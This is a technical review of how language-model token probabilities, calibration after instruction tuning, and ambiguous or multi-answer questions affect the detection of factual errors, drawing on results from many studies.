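Here $c$ is the answer, $Q$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$, and $S_c$ is the set of tokens that can begin $c$. To build the set for the right answer, a program takes every wording in the dataset's answer key (typically 5 to 20 per question), varies the capitalization and the leading space, and keeps the first token of each version. The set usually has 12 to 20 tokens.

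The concept score applies to the words the model wrote, while concept mass adds up the probabilities of the different ways to begin an answer, regardless of which one the model wrote. In the Nabokov example, the concept score is 0.64 and the concept mass is 0.88.

Yeom and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral.

| First token | Probability | Can begin the right answer |
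|---|---|---|
| Mos | 0.312 | no |
| Saint | 0.244 | yes |
| C | 0.131 | yes |
| St | 0.115 | yes |

The paper reports a total probability of 0.501 for the right answer. The three tokens in the table add up to 0.490, so the remaining 0.011 is presumably on forms the table doesn't show. The right answer has more probability than "Mos", but software that always takes the most probable token writes "Mos" and gets the question wrong. Judging answers by token probability would also make "Saint", at 0.244, look more suspect than the wrong answer, at 0.312.

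Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, had already described this splitting of probability in multiple-choice tests, where "computer" can lose probability to "PC" even though they mean the same thing. They corrected for it by reweighting each option according to how likely it is in that kind of task, regardless of the question.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that splitting probability across wordings can't change a model's choice if the other wordings hold less probability than the gap between the top two options. In the cathedral example, the other wordings of the right answer hold 0.257, more than the 0.068 gap between "Mos" and "Saint", so splitting does change the choice.

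### How often the right answer had probability

Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, and the base version of each. Every model answered 3,000 short factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, always taking the most probable token. The team called an error a commitment failure if the right answer had a concept mass of at least 0.2 at the first token.

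The table shows the results for the tuned models. Its last two columns cover only the stricter cases, in which the first token the model wrote could not be the start of the right answer.

| Tuned model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of errors | Strict cases, share of errors | Average probability of the wrong first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 8% | 16% | 2.9% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 11% | 17% | 3.6% | 0.36 |
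| Qwen3.5 4B | 25% | 26% | 5.7% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29% | 32% | 6.0% | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 36% | 41% | 6.0% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31% | 28% | 7.6% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 33% | 8.8% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45% | 47% | 10.2% | 0.49 |

Commitment failures also increased as the models grew, from 453 to 777 in Qwen and from 401 to 780 in Llama, while all other errors fell by more than half. The largest Qwen model comes from an older generation than the rest, so its row reflects a difference in generation as well as size.

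In base models, the wrong first token in the strict cases had a probability of about 0.30 at every model size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning makes larger models commit more sharply to an answer, whether right or wrong, and that larger models "misfire more often on what they know".

### Whether the models knew the answer

The claim that the model knows the right answer is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's wrong answer began with a token that could also begin the right one. For example, the model might write "Adam Levine" when the right answer is Adam Smith. If it gives "Adam" a probability of 0.9 because it is about to name Levine, Smith gets a concept mass of 0.9 as well. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that mass on a shared first token need not reflect belief in the right answer.

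Some of these errors may be right answers that were marked wrong. The team marked a response wrong if it didn't match any wording in the answer key. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) checked answers to Natural Questions by hand and found that such matching severely underestimates accuracy, mostly because models phrase right answers differently from the key. A right answer in an unlisted wording will often begin with a listed token, so it would count as a commitment failure. Judging by the appendix figures, about 260 of the 9B Qwen model's 667 commitment failures had a concept mass of at least 0.8, as we would expect of mislabelled right answers. Larger models give more right answers, so mislabelling could also explain part of the growth with size.

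The strict cases avoid the problem of shared first tokens, but they make up only 2.9% to 10.2% of errors. They can also occur when a well-calibrated model is simply uncertain. Suppose such a model answers 100 questions, and for each one it gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. It chooses the likelier answer and is right 60 times. In the other 40 cases, the right answer had a probability of 0.4, so they all count as commitment failures, even though the model made the best choice it could. A model that learns more will more often narrow a question down to two or three candidates, so the share of such errors can rise with model size even if the model uses its knowledge perfectly well.

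Yeom and colleagues argue that splitting separates these failures from successes. In the 9B Qwen model, they compared 128 strict cases with 840 right answers that also had a concept mass of at least 0.2. The most probable token of the right answer averaged 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the successes. But the model mostly failed where it gave the right answer less probability in total. The paper's appendix reports an average concept mass of about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the successes, although the paper describes the two groups as having the same amount of probability on the right answer.

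Splitting mattered even less in the largest tuned models. In the typical strict case, a single token held at least 99% of the right answer's concept mass, and the wrong token had about one and a half times as much probability as all the right ones together. Grouping tokens by answer and choosing the group with the highest total corrected only 1.8% of the strict cases for the 72B Qwen model and 2.4% for the 70B Llama, or about two and four answers out of 3,000, respectively. It corrected 6.7% and 5.7% for their base versions, where probability was split more between wordings. The cathedral example is therefore unusual, especially for tuned models, the kind most people use.

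Tuning doesn't explain the overall rate of commitment failures either. The two largest base models had rates of 42% and 40%, compared with 41% and 47% for the tuned versions. For longer answers, the evidence is contradictory. The paper's main text reports that when the 9B Qwen model named the wrong thing in a full sentence, the right answer had an average concept mass of 0.77 at that point. The appendix describes what appears to be the same experiment but reports almost no mass on the right answer at any point.

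Concept mass ranked the 9B model's answers better than token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.89 compared with 0.81. But computing it requires the answer key, and anyone who has the key can check the answer directly. A usable detector would have to group the likely tokens by meaning without the key, then add up the probabilities in the group that matches the model's answer.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give better evidence, in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, that large models fail to produce facts they have learned. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four questions about it. Two of the questions reversed the direction, for example by asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where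 Oasis played theirs. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25% to 33%. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

This supports the general idea that larger models' errors increasingly involve facts they have learned. It doesn't show that the right answer had a high probability when the model made the error, because Calderon and colleagues scored only the text of the responses.

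### What instruction tuning does to confidence

The rise in the wrong token's probability, from 0.31 to 0.57 in tuned Qwen models, fits a larger body of evidence that tuning can worsen calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) provides an early example in a chart comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. The base model's probabilities were well calibrated, and the training made their calibration substantially worse. The training hardly changed the model's capability, as its average score on multiple-choice exams was 73.7% before and 74.0% after.

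Later measurements mostly agree. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) compared seven pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Calibration error rose in every pair, for example from 0.04 to 0.48 in the largest Gemma 3 model, although accuracy changed by no more than three points. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found that confidence rose and calibration worsened in three more pairs, while accuracy changed little.

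Tuning doesn't always worsen calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight model pairs on sorting users' messages by purpose. Tuning worsened calibration in five pairs and improved it in three, roughly halving the error in two of those three. These numbers are less certain because the study could only approximate confidence from free text, but the result shows that the effect of tuning depends on the task.

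Calibration also depends on the kind of training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained only on examples of good responses were better calibrated than a version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses. This matches their theory, which predicts calibration only for training that minimises cross-entropy loss.

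Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, followed Llama 3.1 8B through each stage of Tülu 3, a publicly documented training process. They asked 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence by the normalised product of the answer's token probabilities. The last column of the table, calculated from their percentages, shows how far a user could trust an answer given with at least 0.95 confidence.

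| Version | Wrong and at least 0.95, share of all answers | Right and at least 0.95, share of all answers | Accuracy of answers at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28% | 6.5% | 96% |
| After training on example responses | 1.16% | 13.3% | 92% |
| After DPO | 2.79% | 21.3% | 88% |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 3.83% | 24.6% | 87% |

Each stage raised the model's confidence in both right and wrong answers. A threshold of 0.95 would accept four times as many answers from the final model as from the base model, but their error rate would be about three times as high.

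Across five other comparisons of base and tuned models, Huang and colleagues found that tuning multiplied the number of wrong answers with a probability above 0.95 by 10 to 35. Accuracy above that threshold was 96% to 97% for the base models and 74% to 89% for the tuned ones. These figures are approximate because the paper's tables are inconsistent, though all of them show the same direction of change. For the tuned Qwen3 8B, one table lists 1,768 such errors and another lists 924.

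These very confident errors are mostly a different group from the strict commitment failures. If the right answer has a concept mass of at least 0.2, a wrong first token can have a probability of at most 0.8, so a strict threshold would usually catch the error. In the tuned Mistral 7B's confident errors, which a detector is most likely to miss, the right answer usually had very little probability. Its token was the model's first choice in only 3.8% of cases and ranked below fiftieth in over a third. When the team sampled new answers to such questions at a temperature of 0.7, the model repeated the same false answer 68% of the time and gave the right one only 7% of the time.

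### Whether larger models are better calibrated

Larger tuned models often have lower calibration errors, but not because they express more doubt. The table uses Hu and colleagues' results for tuned models. The last column is the sum of calibration error and accuracy, which equals the average confidence if a model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Tuned model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
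|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14% | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30% | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40% | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48% | 0.48 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 33% | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 0.45 | 0.88 |

In Gemma, the error fell as model size increased because accuracy rose faster than confidence. In Qwen, confidence rose so much that the smallest model had the lowest error. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for confidence that models state in words. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, and calibration improved only because accuracy approached that level.

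This explains why the larger tuned model had a lower calibration error in all three families that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested. It may also explain an early comparison in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023). When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 at the same probability.

Nakkiran and colleagues point out that an overconfident model that is right 80% of the time can't have a calibration error above 0.20, because its confidence can't exceed 1. Apart from this limit, they found little relation between accuracy and calibration in overconfident models. Base models were well calibrated on short answers at every size, even below a billion parameters.

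For a detector, calibration matters less than ranking, meaning whether right answers tend to get higher probabilities than wrong ones, which AUROC measures. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) tested 14 tuned models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy correlated strongly with AUROC (0.83) but not significantly with calibration error (−0.21). The average AUROC was 0.52 for Falcon 7B, which was right 29% of the time, and 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, which was right 87% of the time. Within the Llama 3 family, it rose from 0.71 for the 8B model to 0.82 for the 70B model. Tuning had distorted the probabilities without removing their information about which answers were right.

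The short factual questions used by Yeom and colleagues show no such improvement. The AUROC of token probability was 0.76 for the smallest tuned Qwen model, peaked at 0.83 for the 4B model and fell to 0.71 for the 72B model. For Llama it was 0.74 at 1B and 0.72 at 70B. The largest base models did slightly better than their tuned versions, at 0.78 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Right answers marked as wrong may have lowered the figures for the large models, and free text can split probability among several wordings of an answer, which single-letter answers avoid. Still, the results of Plaut and colleagues may not carry over from exam questions to the names and dates that concept scores are meant to check.

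### Attempts at repair

One explanation for the overconfidence lies in the DPO loss. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For a constant $\beta$, the loss on the pair and its slope are:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

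The slope's magnitude is $0.5\beta$ when $\Delta$ is zero and about $0.018\beta$ when $\beta\Delta$ is 4. It shrinks but never reaches zero, so widening the gap always improves the training objective, even if the model has not learned the fact.

Huang and colleagues therefore put a ceiling on $\beta\Delta$ and set it lower where the original model was uncertain. A pair above the ceiling no longer affects training. After eight passes over the same preference data, Mistral 7B gave 1,559 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95, 35% fewer than the 2,409 under ordinary DPO. After one pass, the reduction was only 2.4%, so the method mainly prevents damage from prolonged training.

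Another repair, used in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), is to add more training on example responses after reinforcement learning. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) instead changes the training on examples by using label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others, so the model gains less from being nearly certain. This lowered calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy. Hu and colleagues merge a tuned model with its base version to recover some of the calibration lost in tuning.

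*DiCal* (2026) uses the base model's confidence to choose a temperature for the tuned model, without changing the tuned model or needing labelled answers. Like other kinds of recalibration, this does little to help a detector that ranks answers badly.

These methods all require access to the model's training, weights or probabilities, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose a method that some users can apply through an ordinary chat interface. They found that tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. Their method is therefore to paste the model's answer into a new user message and ask how likely it is to be right. With confidence stated as a percentage, this lowered calibration error by 0.18 on average. The errors had been between 0.41 and 0.71 in the usual chat format, so the percentages were still far from reliable.

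## Questions with several right answers or an unclear meaning

Probability can be split between different correct answers, as well as between wordings of one answer, such as "Saint Petersburg" and "St Petersburg". Grouping answers by meaning combines the probabilities of the wordings, but not those of the different answers.

### How right answers share probability

Suppose a user asks a model to name one of the four moons of Jupiter that Galileo discovered. Io, Europa, Ganymede and Callisto are all correct. If the model has learned all four names and is equally likely to give any of them, each has a probability of 0.25, so its answer looks doubtful although it can't be wrong. Now suppose the user asks which of the four is the largest, and the model hasn't learned the answer. If it again gives each name a probability of 0.25, it will be right only one time in four.

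| Question | What the model knows | Probability of its answer | Entropy | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of the moons | All four names | 0.25 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Name one of the moons | Only Io | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Which is the largest? | The names but not the sizes | 0.25 | 1.39 | 25% |
| Which is the largest? | Ganymede is the largest | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

No threshold can separate the first row from the third. Semantic entropy is also 1.39 in both, because the four names have different meanings. In general, $N$ equally probable right answers each have a probability of $1/N$ and a negative logprob of $\log N$, so a model can look less certain the more right answers there are. The same thing happens in longer texts, which is why *A Bronx Tale* looked suspicious in Taral Hicks's biography.

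Real models rarely split their probability so evenly. In *MAQA*, Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with several right answers. As the number of right answers grew, the highest probability of a right answer fell, but the sum of the top five probabilities stayed about the same. They suggest that models favour a few answers however many are right.

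Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, controlled the number of right answers more tightly. They wrote 12,000 questions from templates, such as one asking for a person who won a given award between two years. Widening the range of years raised the number from one to two, four or six. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent.

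| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Confidence from perplexity | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence the model states | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Accuracy rose while every measure of confidence fell. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.81 on the questions with one answer, but 0.74 on all four kinds of question combined. The effect was stronger in the larger model. Agreement between samples was 15 percentage points lower on questions with six right answers than on those with one for the 70B Llama, and 6 points lower for the 8B version, probably because the larger model had learned more of the answers.

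### Settling on one reading

An unclear question can cause the opposite error. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separate doubt about what a question means from doubt about its answer. If $d$ is a possible reading of question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ is:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_d P(a \mid d)\,P(d \mid q)$$

One of their examples is the question of where "the new fallout game" takes place. Suppose half the people who ask mean *Fallout 76*, set in Appalachia, and half mean *Fallout 4*, set in Boston. If the model assigns the first reading a probability of 0.95 and always gives the correct setting for the game it picks, "Appalachia" gets a probability of 0.95, although only half the users wanted that answer. The probability measures how strongly the model favors a reading, not whether the user meant it.

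Cole and colleagues concluded from tests on Google's PaLM model that answer probabilities help somewhat with doubt about the answer but can't detect doubt about what the question means. They also tried to predict from the model's outputs which questions were ambiguous. Their best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

### One question in three versions

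Datasets of clear and unclear questions usually also differ in subject and difficulty, so a detector may do worse on one for reasons unrelated to clarity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) avoids this by using three versions of each question. It starts with 592 MAQA questions that have several right answers and uses GPT-5 to rewrite them.

- **One answer.** The team picked one of the valid answers at random, and GPT-5 added a clue that ruled out the others. Annotators checked the facts with a Google search.
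- **Several answers.** GPT-5 rephrased the original question to ask for a single example, such as one of the two main factions in the English Civil War.
- **Unclear.** GPT-5 removed a key detail from the one-answer version. For example, a question about a language spoken "in the Jammu region" became one about a language spoken "in that region". Annotators checked that no reading was much more likely than the others.

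| Version | Accepted | Accepted after edits | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 497 | 67 | 28 |
| Several answers | 543 | 48 | 1 |
| Unclear | 348 | 218 | 26 |

GPT-5 did worst on the unclear version, where it tended to remove either too little or so much that the question became "Who said that?" The team kept only the triplets in which all three versions passed, leaving 539 triplets (1,617 questions).

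Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 answered each question in one sentence. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched a human annotator's on at least 98% of a sample from each version. For an unclear question, GPT-5 accepted only a response that asked for clarification, pointed out the problem or declined to answer. The models almost never did this. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 3.5% of the unclear questions, and three of the five models never did.

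The team then compared 16 uncertainty methods. Five used token probabilities, five measured agreement between samples, five combined the two approaches, and one asked the model to state its confidence. The table shows some of the methods, with each one's prediction rejection ratio averaged over the five models. The team calculated the ratio from a curve that ended after 75% of the answers had been discarded.

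| Method | One answer | Several answers | One answer and unclear | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 | 0.372 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 | 0.401 |
| Number of different meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
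| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

On average, all 16 methods did worse in each of the three harder settings, so switching from token probabilities to sampling doesn't solve the problem. Having several valid answers made right answers look more doubtful, while answers to unclear questions looked less doubtful than ordinary wrong answers.

The averages hide large differences between models. Sequence probability gave these results:

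| Model | One answer | Several answers | One answer and unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.503 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.395 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.707 | 0.206 | 0.476 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.495 | 0.284 | 0.424 |

The 70B Llama alone accounts for about 60% of the average drop when questions have several answers. Four of the 16 methods improved slightly on those questions for the 8B Llama, and seven did for Qwen, by at most 0.064. The team suggests that smaller models may know only one valid answer and keep giving it, which fits Wang and colleagues' results.

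Grading may also contribute to the large drops. Accepting any of several answers should make a question easier, and the three smaller models were more accurate on these questions. But accuracy fell from 88% to 85% for the 70B Llama and from 95% to 92% for GPT-4.1. If MAQA's answer lists omit some valid answers, a model that gives more of the valid answers will have more correct answers marked wrong. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the one-answer questions and 44 on the several-answer ones, so a few wrong labels could change its results considerably.

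Newer models had the same problem. The team tested five text-only methods on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, and each did worse in all three harder settings. GPT-5.4's stated confidence held up best, falling from 0.625 to 0.542 with all three versions combined.

### Why the probabilities aren't enough

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why uncertainty scores work with one right answer and can fail with several. They compare the model's probabilities $p$ over possible answers, grouped by meaning, with a true distribution $p^*$. The model's error is the divergence between the two:

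$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_i p^*_i \log \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

If there is only one right answer, $p^*$ gives it a probability of 1, and the error is the right answer's negative logprob. High entropy then guarantees a large error, because no answer, including the right one, can have a high probability. With four answers at 0.25 each, the error is 1.39.

Low entropy doesn't guarantee a small error, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a well-trained model can't be confidently wrong often. If it gives a wrong answer a probability of at least 0.95, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.05, so the loss is at least 3.0. Suppose the model's average loss is 0.3 and it is this confident on 80% of questions. Then at most 0.3 / (3.0 × 0.8), or 12.5%, of its confident answers can be wrong.

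Neither argument holds when several answers can be right. If a model gives each of the four moons 0.25, its error is zero when the true distribution also gives each moon 0.25, and 1.39 when only one moon is right. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any distribution a model gives over $K$ answers, one possible true distribution makes the error zero and another makes it at least $\log K$. A formula that uses only the model's probabilities gives the same score in both cases, so it can't reliably distinguish ignorance from a choice between valid answers.

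This proof rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often the scores fail in practice. To measure that, the team estimated the true distribution of answers to real questions by counting how often each valid answer appeared in Wikipedia together with keywords from the question. For the components of the fire triangle, this gave heat 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. They annotated 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA, a collection of search questions that can have more than one reading. They then tested base and tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how well each score ranked questions by the size of the model's error, where a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

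| Score | TriviaQA, one answer | MAQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum sentence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Small network trained on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

On the most ambiguous questions, many of the scores did worse than guessing. High entropy there tended to mean that the model had matched the true distribution well.

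These results depend on strong assumptions. The theory treats answering as a choice from a fixed set of meanings and assumes that the model could represent the true distribution. The experiments assume that a fact's frequency in text shows how often a model should give it as an answer. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from other text collections, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown models approach such frequencies, even with unlimited data.

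The definition of error matters even more. Suppose a model gives "oxygen" a probability of 0.98 and "heat" and "fuel" 0.01 each, when the true distribution gives all three the same probability. Its error is 1.98, higher than that of the model guessing which moon is largest, although "oxygen" is a good answer. So a method that ranks this kind of error almost at random isn't necessarily that bad at detecting false statements.

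### Adding up answers or using raw scores

One possible remedy is to add up the probability of every acceptable answer. *Variability Need Not Imply Error* (Ilia and Aziz, 2024) samples ten answers and has another model judge whether each is acceptable under any plausible reading of the question. The share of acceptable answers is the confidence score. For "What is a date?", answers about fruit, calendars and romance would all count. This method ranked answers better than semantic entropy in tests on the older OPT models. However, it relies on the judge to recognise acceptable answers, and a judge that can do so could also check the model's answer directly.

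Wang and colleagues avoid the judge by adding the sequence probabilities of all the sampled answers. For the 70B Llama, this gave an AUROC of 0.77 on their full mixture of questions, compared with 0.74 for perplexity. The sum probably works because a model that hasn't learned the answer usually spreads its probability over many wrong answers, so a few samples capture little of the total. It can't help if the probability is split between only a few answers. In the moon example, the sum would be the same for both questions.

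Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that the softmax removes the information that a detector needs. They asked Llama 2 for the name of a president, and its most probable first token, which began "Barack", had a probability of only 0.377. To explain what the softmax removes, they imagine a question that appears in the training data either three times, with three different answers, or 3,000 times, with the same three answers. The probabilities could be identical in both cases, but they argue that the logits would be higher in the second because the model has accumulated more evidence.

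Their method, LogTokU, treats the top $K$ logits $\alpha_1, \ldots, \alpha_K$ as amounts of evidence. It measures the model's lack of knowledge as:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k + 1)}$$

A second quantity, AU, measures how evenly the evidence is spread. The reliability of a token is $1 / (\text{AU} \cdot \text{EU})$, so a token looks unreliable only if the evidence is both weak and spread out. For example, logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities as logits of 30 and 28 (0.88 and 0.12), but the second pair has a lower EU (0.033 instead of 0.050) and a higher reliability (44 instead of 29).

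The theoretical case for this is weak. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the cross-entropy loss, so the loss doesn't directly reward a model for raising them all on familiar questions. Ma and colleagues rewrite the loss as a sum that includes a term restraining the logits, and argue that this makes the size of the logits meaningful. But the rewritten loss is equal to the original, so it can't penalise such a shift either. Logits might still track familiarity for other reasons, but only experiments can show whether they do.

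The experiments are more encouraging. Ma and colleagues tested LogTokU on six Llama models using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 to 0.68 for probability and 0.64 to 0.73 for entropy. However, they scored the answers automatically by similarity to reference texts, and didn't separate questions by their number of right answers.

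A second test, closer to the problem of several right answers, had the models label the emotions in tweets, which can express more than one. Each method determined when to add a second label, which scored plus one point if correct and minus one if wrong. LogTokU beat the best alternative for all six models, by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points on a normalised scale. But using LogTokU requires the model's weights, because APIs that report probabilities do so after the softmax.

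### Detecting ambiguity separately

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (June 2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, trained small networks to predict from uncertainty scores whether an answer was wrong. They call the highest sequence probability among the sampled answers "surprisingly robust" because it often predicted errors better than semantic entropy did on ambiguous datasets.

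They then trained another network to estimate the probability $\hat{a}$ that a question was ambiguous. One version of their detector combines two error predictors, $E_u$ for clear questions and $E_a$ for ambiguous ones:

$$\hat{c} = (1-\hat{a})\,E_u(x) + \hat{a}\,E_a(x)$$

Here $x$ is the uncertainty score or scores, and $\hat{c}$ is the predicted tendency to be wrong. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio for Qwen3 14B with and without the ambiguity estimate.

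| Score | AmbigQA, without | AmbigQA, with | TriviaQA, without | TriviaQA, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sequence probability | 0.483 | 0.512 | 0.738 | 0.758 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.421 | 0.513 | 0.641 | 0.759 |
| Semantic Energy | 0.392 | 0.520 | 0.754 | 0.778 |
| All six scores together | 0.555 | 0.571 | 0.787 | 0.795 |

Sequence probability is only relatively robust here. It did much worse on AmbigQA than on TriviaQA, though AmbigQA is also harder for the model. Semantic Energy, a later method from a team that included Ma, groups samples by meaning and scores them with raw logits. Without the ambiguity estimate, it did worse than sequence probability on AmbigQA, so using raw scores does not reliably solve the problem of ambiguity.

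The ambiguity estimate may have helped partly for reasons unrelated to ambiguity. It was only moderately accurate, with an AUROC of about 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA, yet it often improved error prediction more than the true ambiguity labels did. With semantic entropy on AmbigQA, the estimate raised the ratio to 0.513, compared with 0.471 for the true labels. The team suggests that a graded probability is more useful than a yes/no label. The estimate may also reflect how hard the question is. When the detector already had all six scores, the gain was only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA.

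### How both findings can hold

The studies reach different conclusions partly because they count different things as errors. Suppose, as before, that a model answers "Appalachia" with probability 0.95 when half the users mean a game set in Boston.

| Study | What counts as an error | Verdict on "Appalachia" |
|---|---|---|
| Staliūnaitė and colleagues | An answer that fits no valid reading | Right |
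| *Why Don't You Know?* | Any answer that doesn't address the ambiguity | Wrong |
| Tomov and colleagues | A difference from the true distribution | Error of 0.83 |

High probability suggests that an answer is correct under the first rule but is misleading under the second. Under the third, the model would do best by giving each place a probability of 0.5, so either answer would look doubtful to a detector. Sequence probability can therefore be robust in one study and perform close to chance in another, even when both use questions from AmbigQA.

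In tests of Llama 3 8B, Yang and colleagues found that the highest first-token probability was affected more by questions with several right answers than by ambiguous ones. Its AUROC fell from 0.82 on questions with one answer to 0.70 on MAQA's questions with several. Ambiguity lowered it only from 0.79 to 0.77 on AmbigQA. They explain that most ambiguous questions still ask for a single answer, so the model picks one reading and doesn't split its probability among several.

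A trivia app can reasonably accept an answer to any valid reading of a question, so sequence probability may be good enough for it. But if someone asks for the usual dose of a medicine without saying which one, an answer about the wrong medicine is dangerous even if it is accurate, and a high probability doesn't show that the answer is about the right medicine.

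## False answers made probable by training data or by the prompt

Patterns in the training text can give a wrong answer a high probability even if the model never learned the right one. A surname ending in "kov", for example, suggests a Russian birthplace. A false statement in the prompt can also make a wrong answer probable, even if the model learned the right one.

### A surname that suggests a birthplace

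Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested the effect of such patterns by writing their own training data. They invented 20,000 people, each with a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes, such as birth city, university and employer. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on texts that described 10,000 of these people, each in 50 ways. They then trained the models to answer questions about 5,000 of those 10,000.

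The strength of the pattern, $\rho$, was the probability that a person's attribute was the one assigned to their surname. Otherwise, a program chose the attribute at random from all possible values. If there are $K$ birth cities, the chance that someone comes from the city assigned to their surname is:

$$P = \rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}$$

With 100 cities, this chance is 0.01 when $\rho$ is 0, 0.505 when it is 0.5 and 0.901 when it is 0.9.

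To test detectors, the team took 2,000 people from the training data and changed their middle names to create new people who weren't in it. They asked for the birthplaces of people in both groups and counted any answer about a new person as a hallucination. When $\rho$ is 0, a model should give a memorised birthplace a probability near 1 and any birthplace for a new person a low probability, but when $\rho$ is 0.9, it can reasonably give its guess about a new person a probability of 0.9.

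Detection could still work if memorised answers had higher probabilities than guesses, but in the experiment the two became much harder to tell apart as $\rho$ rose. The AUROCs fell sharply for perplexity, two entropy scores, and two detectors that use the model's internals, one based on attention and the other a linear probe. The same happened when the team continued training SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text.

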